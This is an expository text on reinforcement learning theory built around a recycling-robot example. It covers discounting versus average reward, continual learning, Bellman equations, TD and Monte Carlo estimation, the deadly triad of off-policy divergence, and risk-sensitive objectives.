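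Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏGₜ₊ₖ

If each time step is ten minutes, an hour of recharging discounts the reward for cans collected afterwards by γ⁶. Counting the recharge as a single decision would discount it by only γ, regardless of how long it took.

Sutton and Barto use one discounted formula for both episodic and continuing tasks. They treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 then becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which has the same sum. The discount factor γ may equal 1 if the sum stays finite, for example because every episode ends.

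Episodic and continuing tasks share a formula for the return, but adding a constant to every reward can affect them differently. In a continuing task, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episodic task, the ranking can change. For example, if an agent in a maze receives −1 for each step until it escapes, adding 2 to each reward turns it into +1, and the agent then does best by never leaving.

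### Is the discount part of the goal?

Sometimes γ expresses something the designer wants. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a maze-running robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and does not improve. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so a faster escape earns no more. With γ at 0.9, escaping on the tenth step is worth 0.39 at the start, and escaping on the twentieth is worth 0.14. A discount can also describe a fact about the world. If the task has a probability of 1 − γ of ending permanently after each step, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted return.

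In other tasks, γ is there to keep a sum finite. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman" and shows how it can do harm. In its example, an agent starts five moves from a goal, and the moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total cost is 15 for reaching the goal and infinite for staying. With a discount of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the best policy is to stay at the start forever, even if the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal.

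Raising the discount factor γ to 0.95 fixes this example, but other problems need a higher value. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a result that, for any fixed γ below 1, there are problems in which it leads to the wrong policy.

### The average reward per step

For a task without an end, one can drop γ and judge each policy by the reward it earns per step in the long run. Under mild conditions, an agent following a fixed policy π spends a settled share of its time, d(s), in each state s, wherever it started. If r(s) is the expected next reward there, the average reward is

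r̄(π) = Σₛ d(s) r(s)

One robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. It leaves the high state with probability 0.2 at each step and always leaves the low state after one step, so it spends five sixths of its steps in the high state. Searching there earns a reward of 2 and recharging earns 0, so its average reward is 1.67 per step. A robot that always searches spends two thirds of its steps in the high state, and its searches from the low state earn 0 on average, so its average reward is 1.33 per step.

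| Policy | Share of steps with a high battery | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 5/6 | 1.67 |
| Always search | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Search when high, wait when low | 0 | 1 |

The third robot spends some time in the high state at first, but once the battery runs low, it never leaves the low state.

These averages rank the policies without a discount rate, but anything that happens only for a limited time doesn't affect them. A robot that did nothing for its first year and then worked perfectly would have the same average as one that worked perfectly from the start. The averages are also hard to compare if an agent can make a mistake it can never undo, because its long-run average then depends on early chance events.

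### Discounting when the agent cannot represent every policy

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) go further in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, arguing that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks whenever the agent is small compared with its world. Sutton is a co-author, although his textbook with Barto uses discounting for most continuing tasks.

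Their argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, one whose discounted return is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. In a finite MDP such a policy always exists. But a large problem has too many states to list, so the agent uses function approximation, computing its choices from a limited set of adjustable numbers, such as neural network weights. It can represent only some of the possible policies, and usually not the optimal one. Naik and colleagues point out that there may be no best policy among those it can represent, because one policy may do better than another from some states and worse from others.

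This can happen with the robot if its program is so limited that it must either always search or always wait. With γ at 0.5, always waiting is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 from either state, while always searching is worth 3.5 from a high battery and 1 from a low one. Searching is therefore better from a high battery and waiting is better from a low one, so the definition does not determine which is better overall.

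The problem does not arise for every γ. At γ = 0.9, always searching is worth 14.4 from high and 11.3 from low, while always waiting is worth 10 from either, so searching is better from both states. With many states and policies, however, the ranking of policies is unlikely to be the same from every state.

Choosing between policies requires a single number for each, and an obvious candidate is a weighted average of the policy's values over the states. In episodic tasks, people put all the weight on the starting state. But an agent in a continuing task may never return to that state, and Naik and colleagues see no reason why its first few steps should determine which policy is best. An alternative is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it. For the robot that always searches, this gives 2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2.67. Multiplying by 1 − γ, or 0.5, gives 1.33, which is the average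 reward. The same relation holds for any γ below 1, so the discount doesn't affect which policy ranks highest.

In every finite MDP, the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward if γ is above some critical value. Setting γ that high is not a practical solution, because the critical value depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the agent does not know in advance, and because most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

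The argument shows that a discounted continuing task is incomplete until somebody says which states matter, but not that discounting is useless. Naik and colleagues allow that a designer might have good reason to care about particular states, and that an algorithm might keep γ as a setting to tune, with average reward as the real objective. One of their examples shows that the two objectives can lead to different choices. An agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 at the end of five steps. If both options take five steps in all, the second earns twice as much on average, but an agent that maximizes discounted return will choose the first whenever γ is below about 0.84.

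### A discount that varies

Other researchers keep the discount but let it change from one transition to another. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes γ depend on the state, the action and the next state, so that the identity for returns becomes

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Gₜ₊₁

An episode ends wherever this discount is 0. The robot's last search of the day could lead straight to the next morning's first state, with a discount of 0 on that transition and 1 on all the others. This requires no absorbing state, and episodic and continuing tasks differ only in their discounts. White objects more broadly that the usual way of specifying a task mixes facts about the environment with the objective. With a separate discount function, a designer can describe the office once and set several tasks in it.

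Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a similar form from axioms about rational preferences over sequences of events. These axioms don't require the discount to be the same everywhere. It may depend on the state and action, and may even exceed 1 for a while, as long as later rewards eventually lose weight. Bowling and colleagues later derived the discount from an axiom of their own.

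On this view, γ is part of the goal, because it describes how much the future matters in each situation. Recent work still uses this idea. *AdaGamma* (2026), for instance, makes the discount depend on the state. But a varying discount does not answer Naik and colleagues' objection, because an agent that cannot represent every policy still needs a way to weigh one state against another.

### Learning that never ends

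All these definitions assume that there is a best policy to find, after which the agent could stop learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this the second of their three dogmas, "learning as finding a solution". For example, researchers let an agent play a great many games of backgammon or Go until it plays well, and then the learning ends. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would rather treat learning as adaptation that continues for as long as the agent does. They cite Sutton and Barto, who write that an agent is always trying to increase its reward and need never reach the maximum.

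One reason to expect that an agent will always need to keep learning is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent within it can represent. The agent's best summary of its situation will therefore always leave out things that matter, so the world will seem to change unpredictably even if its laws are fixed. A policy that works this month may fail next month because of something the agent lacked the capacity to model.

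Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that four habits of the field conflict with this kind of learning, and propose a replacement for each:

| What researchers usually assume | What Bowling and Elelimy propose |
|---|---|
| The environment is an MDP, often one where the agent can always get back to earlier states | The environment is an arbitrary history process |
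| Learning produces an artifact, such as a policy or value function, for later use | Learning produces behaviour in response to experience |
| The measure of success is the expected sum of rewards | The measure of success is hindsight rationality |
| Test environments are episodic | Test environments have no clear Markov state and no resets |

They think these habits are hard to give up because each supports the others. Anyone who wants a finished policy needs an environment in which a best policy exists, and an MDP guarantees that one does. Measuring the policy's expected return requires many runs from the same start, which episodes provide. Outside the laboratory, nobody can return the world to an earlier state to take a second sample. For example, someone who has read a sentence cannot go back to not having read it.

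A history process is an environment in which the next observation may depend on the whole history, so it need not have a compact Markov state. Bowling and Elelimy keep more of the standard scheme than their title suggests, since their agent still receives observations and rewards and still aims to maximize a discounted sum of rewards.

With so few assumptions, nobody can promise that an agent will approach the best policy. Hindsight rationality asks for something more modest, which is that the agent should not regret failing to make some systematic change to its behaviour. The regret for a change φ, measured over T steps, is

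ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗrᵢ | φ(σ), hₜ] − E[Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗrᵢ | σ, hₜ] )

where t runs from 1 to T and i from t to t + H. The terms mean the following:

- hₜ is the agent's actual history at step t. Bowling and Elelimy treat whatever can happen from there on as a new environment, or "world".
- σ is the agent's learning rule, which picks a policy on the basis of the history.
- φ is a deviation, a systematic change to the policies that σ picks. The simplest kind replaces all of them with one fixed policy.
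- The first expectation is the discounted reward the agent would get from this point if it applied the deviation. The second is what it can expect without it.
- γⁱ⁻ᵗ starts the discounting afresh at each t, so worlds late in the agent's life count as much as early ones.
- H is how far ahead the comparison looks.
- Dividing by T averages the difference over all the worlds the agent has been in.

An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them goes to zero.

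Suppose the robot has a low battery and its learning rule keeps making it wait. We compare this with the deviation "search when high, recharge when low", with γ at 1 and H at 2, so that three rewards count. Waiting earns 3. Recharging and then searching earns 0, then 2, then an expected 1.6, because the battery has a one-in-five chance of running low after the search. The total is 3.6, so the regret is 0.6. Because the robot keeps waiting, the regret is 0.6 at every step, so the average never falls to zero and the robot fails the test. If H were 1, both courses would earn 2 and the robot would pass, so the result depends on the choice of H.

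One of three objections Bowling and Elelimy consider is that an agent seems unable to know what would have happened under a policy it did not follow. They reply that the agent can estimate this from its actual experience by giving more weight to actions that the other policy would have made more likely. This works only if the agent's behaviour is random enough that it sometimes takes those actions.

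A second objection is that an agent that had applied the deviation all along would have ended up in different worlds. Bowling and Elelimy accept this and deliberately leave those worlds out, since nobody can know them. Their measure covers only how much better the agent could have done in the situations it actually reached. They do not discuss the drawback this has when a mistake cannot be undone. If the robot drives down a staircase into an empty basement and cannot get out, no deviation will help it there. Its regret in every later world is zero, so the contribution of the mistake on the stairs to the average goes to zero as T grows.

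The third objection is that regret does not rank agents. Two agents reach different worlds, so the one with less regret may just have had fewer opportunities. Bowling and Elelimy call this "a fair objection" and accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted return. Their measure tests whether an agent is adapting to its circumstances, and it cannot fully replace the return for choosing between two agents.

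### Systems that learn after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, take the argument to commercial systems. Most developers train a policy, fix it, release it and retrain it when its performance has dropped. Behdin and colleagues argue that this wastes information whenever a system cannot find the best policy but still receives a reward after release, such as whether a user accepted its suggestion. They list four reasons why the world keeps changing for such a system:

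- Its own actions alter the world, as when recommendations change what people like.
- Outside conditions shift with the seasons, the market or wear on the hardware.
- Its owners change their goals.
- It meets situations that never arose in training.

Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers collect new data and update the model every one and a half to two hours. It made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers to passengers keep learning while in use, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

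These cases show that learning after release is practical and can be worthwhile. They are weaker evidence that learning must never stop, because neither compares continual learning with frequent retraining on the same data. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of adapting, but object that people, rather than the agent, decide when it happens. Cursor Tab is also a poor example of long-run reinforcement learning, because it maximizes the reward from a single step rather than a return over time.

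Behdin and colleagues exempt some systems from their argument, such as a checkers program that has nothing left to learn because it has provably solved the game. They also reject average reward as a general measure because many real systems can fail irreversibly. They recommend looking at measures such as Bowling and Elelimy's regret instead.

### What the episodic MDP has achieved

Defenders of the older foundations can point to most of the field's famous successes. Bowling and Elelimy list several themselves: the program that reached human level on Atari games, the Go program AlphaGo, a racing-game driver that beat professionals, a controller for balloons in the stratosphere, and the poker program DeepStack, which Bowling helped to build. In each case researchers trained a policy or value function and judged it by its expected return. Many tasks, such as games of Go, do end and restart,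 so episodes describe them accurately.

Episodes also make experiments easier to trust. Repeated runs from the same starting conditions give independent samples of the return, so two researchers can compare their agents fairly. A policy that no longer changes can also be tested extensively before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy may become unsafe as conditions drift from those it was tested in. That is true, but a policy that changes every two hours needs retesting just as often. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and it ran extensive trials that alternated between the old and new systems before the full release.

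The critics' best answer is that researchers chose these tasks because they suited the method. Behdin and colleagues observe that the environments were stable or easy to simulate, or that the system was in use too briefly for the world to change. The record therefore gives little evidence about a robot that must work for ten years in an office that keeps changing.

Direct evidence on such cases is still thin. In one small experiment from 2023, an agent faced an MDP that switched from time to time, and a learner that kept adjusting its estimates did consistently better than one that gradually stopped. Research on continual learning still uses episodes. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that benchmarks in the area usually present a sequence of separate tasks and score the agent on each by its episodic return or success rate. The average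 of these scores measures overall performance. A separate measure, forgetting, is the drop in the agent's score on a task between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence.

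## How long-run consequences are estimated

A robot that recharges a low battery gives up a can now for the sake of cans it will collect later. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the agent needs to compare returns that nobody can observe until the rewards have arrived. It therefore relies on value functions, which give the expected return from a state or from an action taken in a state:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

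q_π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

E_π is the average over everything that could happen when the agent follows the policy π. For q, the agent first takes action a, even if it would choose another under π, and then follows π.

The value of a state depends on the policy. With γ at 0.9, for example, the high-battery state has a higher value for a robot that always searches than for one that always waits.

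### The Bellman equation

The return obeys the identity Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking the average of both sides, starting from state s, shows that the value of s is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected return from the next step onwards. Suppose the next state turns out to be s′. By the Markov property, it makes no difference how the agent got there, so the expected return from that point is simply v_π(s′). Averaging over the agent's possible actions and the environment's possible responses gives the Bellman equation:

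v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv_π(s′)]

The second sum runs over all pairs of next state and reward. The equation covers only the next step explicitly, because v_π(s′) accounts for the expected rewards after that step. But the value of one state depends on the values of others, so one has to find them all together.

For a small problem this is ordinary algebra. Take the robot that searches when its battery is high and waits when it is low, with γ at 0.9:

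v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]

v(low) = 1 + 0.9 v(low)

The second equation gives v(low) = 10, and the first then gives v(high) = 13.57.

To find the best policy, let v\*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The best an agent can do from s is to take the best action now and then carry on in the best way, so the average over actions becomes a maximum:

v\*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv\*(s′)]

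The same reasoning for actions gives

q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ q\*(s′, a′)]

These are the Bellman optimality equations. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, each has exactly one solution. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that an agent that knows v\* can act optimally in the long run by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the best reward plus discounted next value. This lookahead requires the table of probabilities, but an agent that knows q\* can do without it and pick the action with the largest q\* value.

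### The robot's values

The maximum makes the optimality equations awkward to solve directly, so value iteration solves them by repetition. It starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, uses it to compute the right-hand side, and takes the result as the next guess. One pass through all the states is called a sweep.

The table shows the value of each of the robot's actions at each sweep, with γ = 0.9. The highest action value for each battery level becomes that level's new value.

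| Sweep | High: search | High: wait | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2** | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 2 | **3.62** | 2.80 | 1.26 | **1.90** | 1.80 |
| 3 | **4.95** | 4.26 | 2.33 | 2.71 | **3.26** |
| 4 | **6.15** | 5.45 | 3.54 | 3.93 | **4.45** |
| Limit | **16.95** | 16.25 | 14.34 | 14.73 | **15.25** |

After k sweeps, the values are the best returns the robot could expect if it had only k steps left. With one step left and a low battery, it should wait and collect a can. With two steps left, waiting twice is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while recharging and then searching is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Each sweep adds one step to the calculation, so recharging becomes the best choice only in the third sweep, when there is time for two searches after it.

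The values settle slowly. After 50 sweeps the value of the high state is 16.86, and it takes 71 sweeps to come within 0.01 of its final value. The policy, which is to search when high and recharge when low, is correct from the third sweep on, when the values are still less than a third of their final size. This is because the choice of action depends only on the differences between the actions' values, and these settle early.

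The discount guarantees that the process converges. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one sweep, because both calculations use the same rewards and multiply the guessed values of later states by γ. When γ is 0.9, the distance from the guess to the true solution therefore falls by at least a tenth per sweep. There is only one solution, because a sweep would bring two different solutions closer together, but by definition it leaves a solution unchanged.

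### How far ahead the robot must look

Recharging is not the best choice for every γ. A robot that waits forever with a low battery has a value of 1/(1 − γ). For one that recharges, v(low) = γv(high), and substituting this into the equation for the high state gives

v(high) = 2 + γ[0.8v(high) + 0.2γv(high)]

which leads to

v(low) = 2γ / [(1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)]

Recharging is better when this exceeds 1/(1 − γ), or 2γ > 1 + 0.2γ, which holds when γ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Below 5/9, waiting is best with a low battery. At γ = 0.5, for instance, waiting is worth 2 and recharging 1.83. At exactly 5/9 the two are equally good. Searching on a low battery is never best, because its expected reward is 0, like recharging's, but it is less likely to end with a full battery.

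So 5/9 is the robot's critical discount, above which the best discounted policy also earns the highest average reward per step.

### Learning values from experience

Value iteration is a form of dynamic programming, so it needs the full table. For a problem with many states, it takes far less computation than comparing whole policies. With 100 states and three actions per state, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ fixed policies, but a sweep covers only 300 state-action pairs. Backgammon, however, has about 10²⁰ states, so a single sweep at a million states a second would take around three million years.

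Monte Carlo methods need no table. The agent follows a policy, records the return after each visit to a state, and averages the returns. It can keep a running estimate V instead, moving it a fraction α, the step size, of the way towards each new return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, replaces the return with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

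V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The expression in brackets is the TD error. Updating one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping, which dynamic programming does too.

Suppose the robot's estimates are 4 for a high battery and 3 for a low one, and the step size is 0.1. The robot searches with a high battery, receives a reward of 2 and ends with a low battery. The reward plus the discounted estimate for low is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the TD error is 0.7 and the robot can immediately raise its estimate for high to 4.07.

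A Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the shift ends to update its estimate. Suppose the next rewards are 2, −3 and 2, and then the shift ends. The return is 2.83, so the learner lowers its estimate for the high state to 3.88. The update reflects a rescue that happened two steps later, partly through bad luck. TD learning instead uses the estimate for the low state, which draws on every earlier visit to that state and so depends less on what happened this time. But if that estimate of 3 is badly wrong, the error carries over into the estimate for the high state.

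| Method | What it needs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | A model giving all the probabilities | Errors in the model lead to wrong values, and early estimates are wrong because they rest on other wrong estimates |
| Monte Carlo | Complete returns | Returns vary a great deal by chance, so the average settles slowly |
| Temporal-difference | One step of experience and the current estimates | Errors in one estimate spread to others, but each update contains less chance variation |

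A continuing task never produces a complete return. The robot's owner could truncate each return, since at γ = 0.9 all rewards after the first 44 together have less than 1 per cent of the total weight. TD learning avoids the problem because it does not require a complete return.

The two methods can also produce different estimates from the same data. Suppose a learner has records of eight short episodes. One starts in state A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after one reward, which is 1 in six of them and 0 in the seventh. Both methods estimate the value of B as 6/8, or 0.75. Monte Carlo estimates the value of A as 0, because the only return seen from A was 0. TD learning, applied repeatedly to these records, estimates it as 0.75, because A always led to B with a reward of 0 and B's estimated value is 0.75.

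If the states have the Markov property, 0.75 is the better prediction, because an episode that has reached B should continue like any other episode in B. But if the state leaves something out, such as damage that occurs on the way through A, 0 could be closer to the truth. TD learning's advantage depends on the Markov property, so it is lost when the state is incomplete, as with the robot whose battery gauge has failed. Monte Carlo still gives the correct average return for each situation the agent can distinguish, as long as the agent follows the same policy under the same conditions.

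In practice, TD methods have usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks involving chance, though nobody has proved that they must.

### Between one step and the whole return

An agent can also wait for a few rewards before it bootstraps. The n-step return adds up n actual rewards and uses the current estimate for what follows:

Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

The robot's four-step shift shows how much the choice of n can matter. Suppose the battery was high, low, low and high before the four searches, and the estimates are still 4 for high and 3 for low.

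| Rewards used | Calculation | Target for the first state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0.9 × 3 | 4.70 |
| 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 | 6.23 |
| 3 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 4 | 4.29 |
| 4 (all) | 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 2 | 2.83 |

On average, longer returns depend less on the current estimates. The largest error in the expected n-step return, over all states, is at most γⁿ times the largest error in V. But each extra reward adds more randomness, as the change from 6.23 to 4.29 shows. In tests on simple random walks, intermediate values of n have worked better than either extreme.

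An agent can also take a weighted average of all the n-step returns instead of picking one n. The λ-return gives the one-step return a weight of 1 − λ and multiplies the weight by λ for each further step, with the complete return receiving the remaining weight. With λ at 0.5, the four targets have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and their weighted average is 4.80. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo.

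The agent can start using this mixture before the shift ends. The four TD errors in the example are 0.7, 1.7, −2.4 and −2. Multiplied by 1, γλ, (γλ)² and (γλ)³, they add up to 0.80, which is the λ-return minus the old estimate of 4. The agent can therefore keep a fading record of the states it has recently visited, called an eligibility trace, and calculate a small adjustment to each state's estimate whenever a new TD error arrives. These adjustments add up to the λ-return update exactly if the estimates stay fixed during the shift, and approximately if the agent updates them as it goes.

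These methods have convergence guarantees when the agent stores a separate number for each state. For a fixed policy in a finite MDP, one-step TD estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the agent keeps visiting every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the agent can recover from any starting guess, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, and the estimates keep fluctuating, which can be useful when the environment changes. Similar results hold for learning q\* while following a different policy.

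### When the estimates run away

These guarantees require a separate entry for every state, so they do not cover function approximation, where a limited set of weights determines all the values. Changing a weight to correct one state's value also changes the values of other states. This is how the agent generalizes from what it has seen, but it can also make the estimates grow without limit.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows this with a two-state example. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. The discount is 0.99, and every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the agent has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. Both estimates are correct when w = 0.

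Let w start at 10 with a step size of 0.1. The estimate for state 1 is 10, and the target, which is the discounted estimate for state 2, is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The TD error is 9.8, so the agent raises w to 10.98. This also raises the estimate for state 2 to 21.96. Each update from state 1 raises the target by more than it raises the estimate for state 1, so the error keeps growing.

Updates from state 2 move w in the opposite direction, but only slightly. Starting again from w = 10, the estimate is 20 and the target is 19.8, so the error is −0.2. Because the estimate changes twice as fast as w, the update rule doubles the change, and w falls by 0.04. If the agent updates the two states alternately, w reaches about 77,000 after a hundred rounds. A smaller step size would slow the growth but not stop it.

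An agent acting in this world would leave state 1 once and then stay in state 2, where every update brings w closer to 0. But if more than about 4 per cent of the updates come from state 1, w tends to grow. Data is called off-policy when its mix of states differs from what the policy itself would produce. This happens whenever an agent learns from old records, or learns about one policy while following another.

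*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the best-known counterexample, which Leemon Baird constructed in 1995. In his problem, five outer states all lead to one inner state. The agent's data covered the states evenly, and its weights grew without bound. Sutton and Barto later named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The survey uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's successful backgammon program, avoided this failure. It bootstrapped with a neural network, but it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

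Any two of the three elements are safe together in the standard analysis of linear approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. The survey's version of this claim is too strong as a general rule, because even on-policy learning fails in some contrived nonlinear cases. *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in games, also cites an example of on-policy divergence. Having all three elements does not guarantee failure either. In the two-state world, updates from state 1 do no harm if they are a small enough share of the total.

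### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Each of the three elements is hard to give up. Large problems require approximation. Without bootstrapping, the agent must wait for long, noisy returns, and without off-policy data it must discard most of its experience every time its policy changes. Most practical systems keep all three and try to make divergence unlikely.

To keep its learning targets stable, an agent usually computes them with a target network, a second copy of the value network that is updated only occasionally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version used in the deep Q-network, the program behind the early Atari results. The program stores about a million past transitions, learns from random samples of them, and updates the copy about every 10,000 steps.

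A target network makes learning stable between refreshes, but the estimates can still diverge over many refreshes. In the two-state world, suppose the agent freezes its targets, learns from both states equally until w fits the targets as closely as possible, and then refreshes the copy. Each round multiplies w by 6 × 0.99/5, or about 1.19, so w grows without limit.

In *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, Lee, Park and Lee (2025) replace the sudden refreshes of the targets with small continuous changes, which removes the need to choose how often to refresh. They prove convergence only for the tabular case, where the deadly triad does not arise, and rely on experiments for neural networks. *Simple Flow Gradient* (November 2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, still uses slowly changing targets. It also trains several value networks and takes the lowest estimate from a random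 subset of them to counteract overestimation, which tends to occur because an agent looking for the highest estimate often finds one that is high by mistake.

Another approach changes what the learner minimizes. Ordinary TD learning adjusts the estimate but ignores that the target also changes, so it does not steadily reduce any single measure of error. Baird's own remedy was to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, accounting for changes in both. This method converges, but can do so to different values.

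A simple version, which minimizes the squared TD error, can learn the wrong values. Suppose A leads with equal probability to B, which gives a reward of 1, or C, which gives 0, and γ is 1. The true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. Even with these values, the TD error on leaving A is 0.5 or −0.5, because the next state is random. Moving B to 0.75 and C to 0.25 reduces the average squared error, although a reward of 1 always follows B. Averaging the TD error for each state before squaring it would avoid this, but that requires two independent samples of what follows the same state, and an agent usually observes only one.

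Gradient-TD methods use a different measure, the projected Bellman error. One side of the Bellman equation is often a set of values that the approximation cannot represent, so these methods replace it with the closest set that the approximation can represent before measuring the gap between the two sides. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) explains that they do this with an auxiliary variable, a second set of numbers that the agent learns alongside its weights. In the two-state world, such a method would bring w to 0. Off-policy learners often also give more weight to actions that the policy of interest favours, but these weights can become very large and make learning erratic.

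Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that most deep methods still use ordinary TD updates, which can diverge. Gradient-TD methods have strong convergence guarantees, but researchers have rarely used them with deep networks. Earlier versions for nonlinear networks were limited to one-step updates, which made learning slow. The paper extends the error measure that these methods minimize to λ-returns and derives three algorithms, including forms that work with stored experience and forms that learn from each transition as it arrives.

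Theory has also become somewhat more encouraging about unmodified methods. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) study Q-learning, the standard way to learn q\* from off-policy data, with linear approximation. Building on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, they prove that the weights approach a bounded region, and give a rate, if the agent chooses actions by a particular rule that favours high estimates but keeps some randomness. This is consistent with the counterexamples because those fix the mix of data in advance, whereas here the agent's behaviour changes with its estimates. However, staying within a bounded region is weaker than converging, and the values in that region need not be accurate.

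*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports a stronger guarantee for a modified algorithm with a target network and a cap on the estimates. Halving its error takes roughly four times as much data, until the limits of the approximation prevent further improvement. The paper also describes the theory of Q-learning with function approximation as still not fully understood. Engineers can usually keep the estimates stable, but no method yet combines the speed of ordinary TD learning with a general guarantee for deep networks.

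### Goals that are not expected sums

The Bellman equation has another limit, which better algorithms would not remove. Its derivation relies on the expected value of a sum being equal to the sum of the expected values, and many other ways of judging a return lack this property.

Suppose an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and then chooses whether its second and final reward is 0 or 1. The agent's owner dislikes uncertainty and scores a policy by its average undiscounted return minus three times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the return from its mean.

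| Rule for the second reward | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Always choosing 1 scores 0.75 and choosing at random scores no better, so 0.75 is the best score for a rule that ignores the first reward. Choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1. The agent then has to turn down a reward of 1 whenever it has just received one, so that its total is the same as if the first reward had been 0.

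Working backwards from the last step misses this. At that step nothing is uncertain and 1 is better than 0, so the agent takes 1 every time and ends up with 0.75. The best choice there depends on a reward already received and on what the agent would have done had that reward been different, though neither affects which rewards are still available. An agent that followed the better rule would also have reason to abandon it halfway, because once the first reward is 1, taking another 1 gives a higher total with no remaining risk.

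The difficulty lies in choosing a policy. For a fixed policy, an agent can calculate the variance by recursion if it keeps two numbers for each state, the average return and the average squared return. Writing G′ for the return from the next step, the second number obeys

E[G²] = E[R²] + 2γE[RG′] + γ²E[G′²]

The right-hand side uses only the next reward and the two numbers for the next state. The variance is then E[G²] − (E[G])². In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) trace this idea to the 1980s and note that it extends to averages of higher powers. As far as anyone knows, it does not extend to quantiles such as the median, or to the average of the worst 10 per cent of returns, a common measure of risk in finance.

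Distributional reinforcement learning deals with such measures by estimating the whole probability distribution of the return. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′)

where S′ and A′ are the next state and action. This is a Bellman equation for distributions. For instance, searching and recharging from a low battery both have an expected next reward of 0, but recharging always gives 0, while searching gives 2 or −3. A distributional method keeps that difference.

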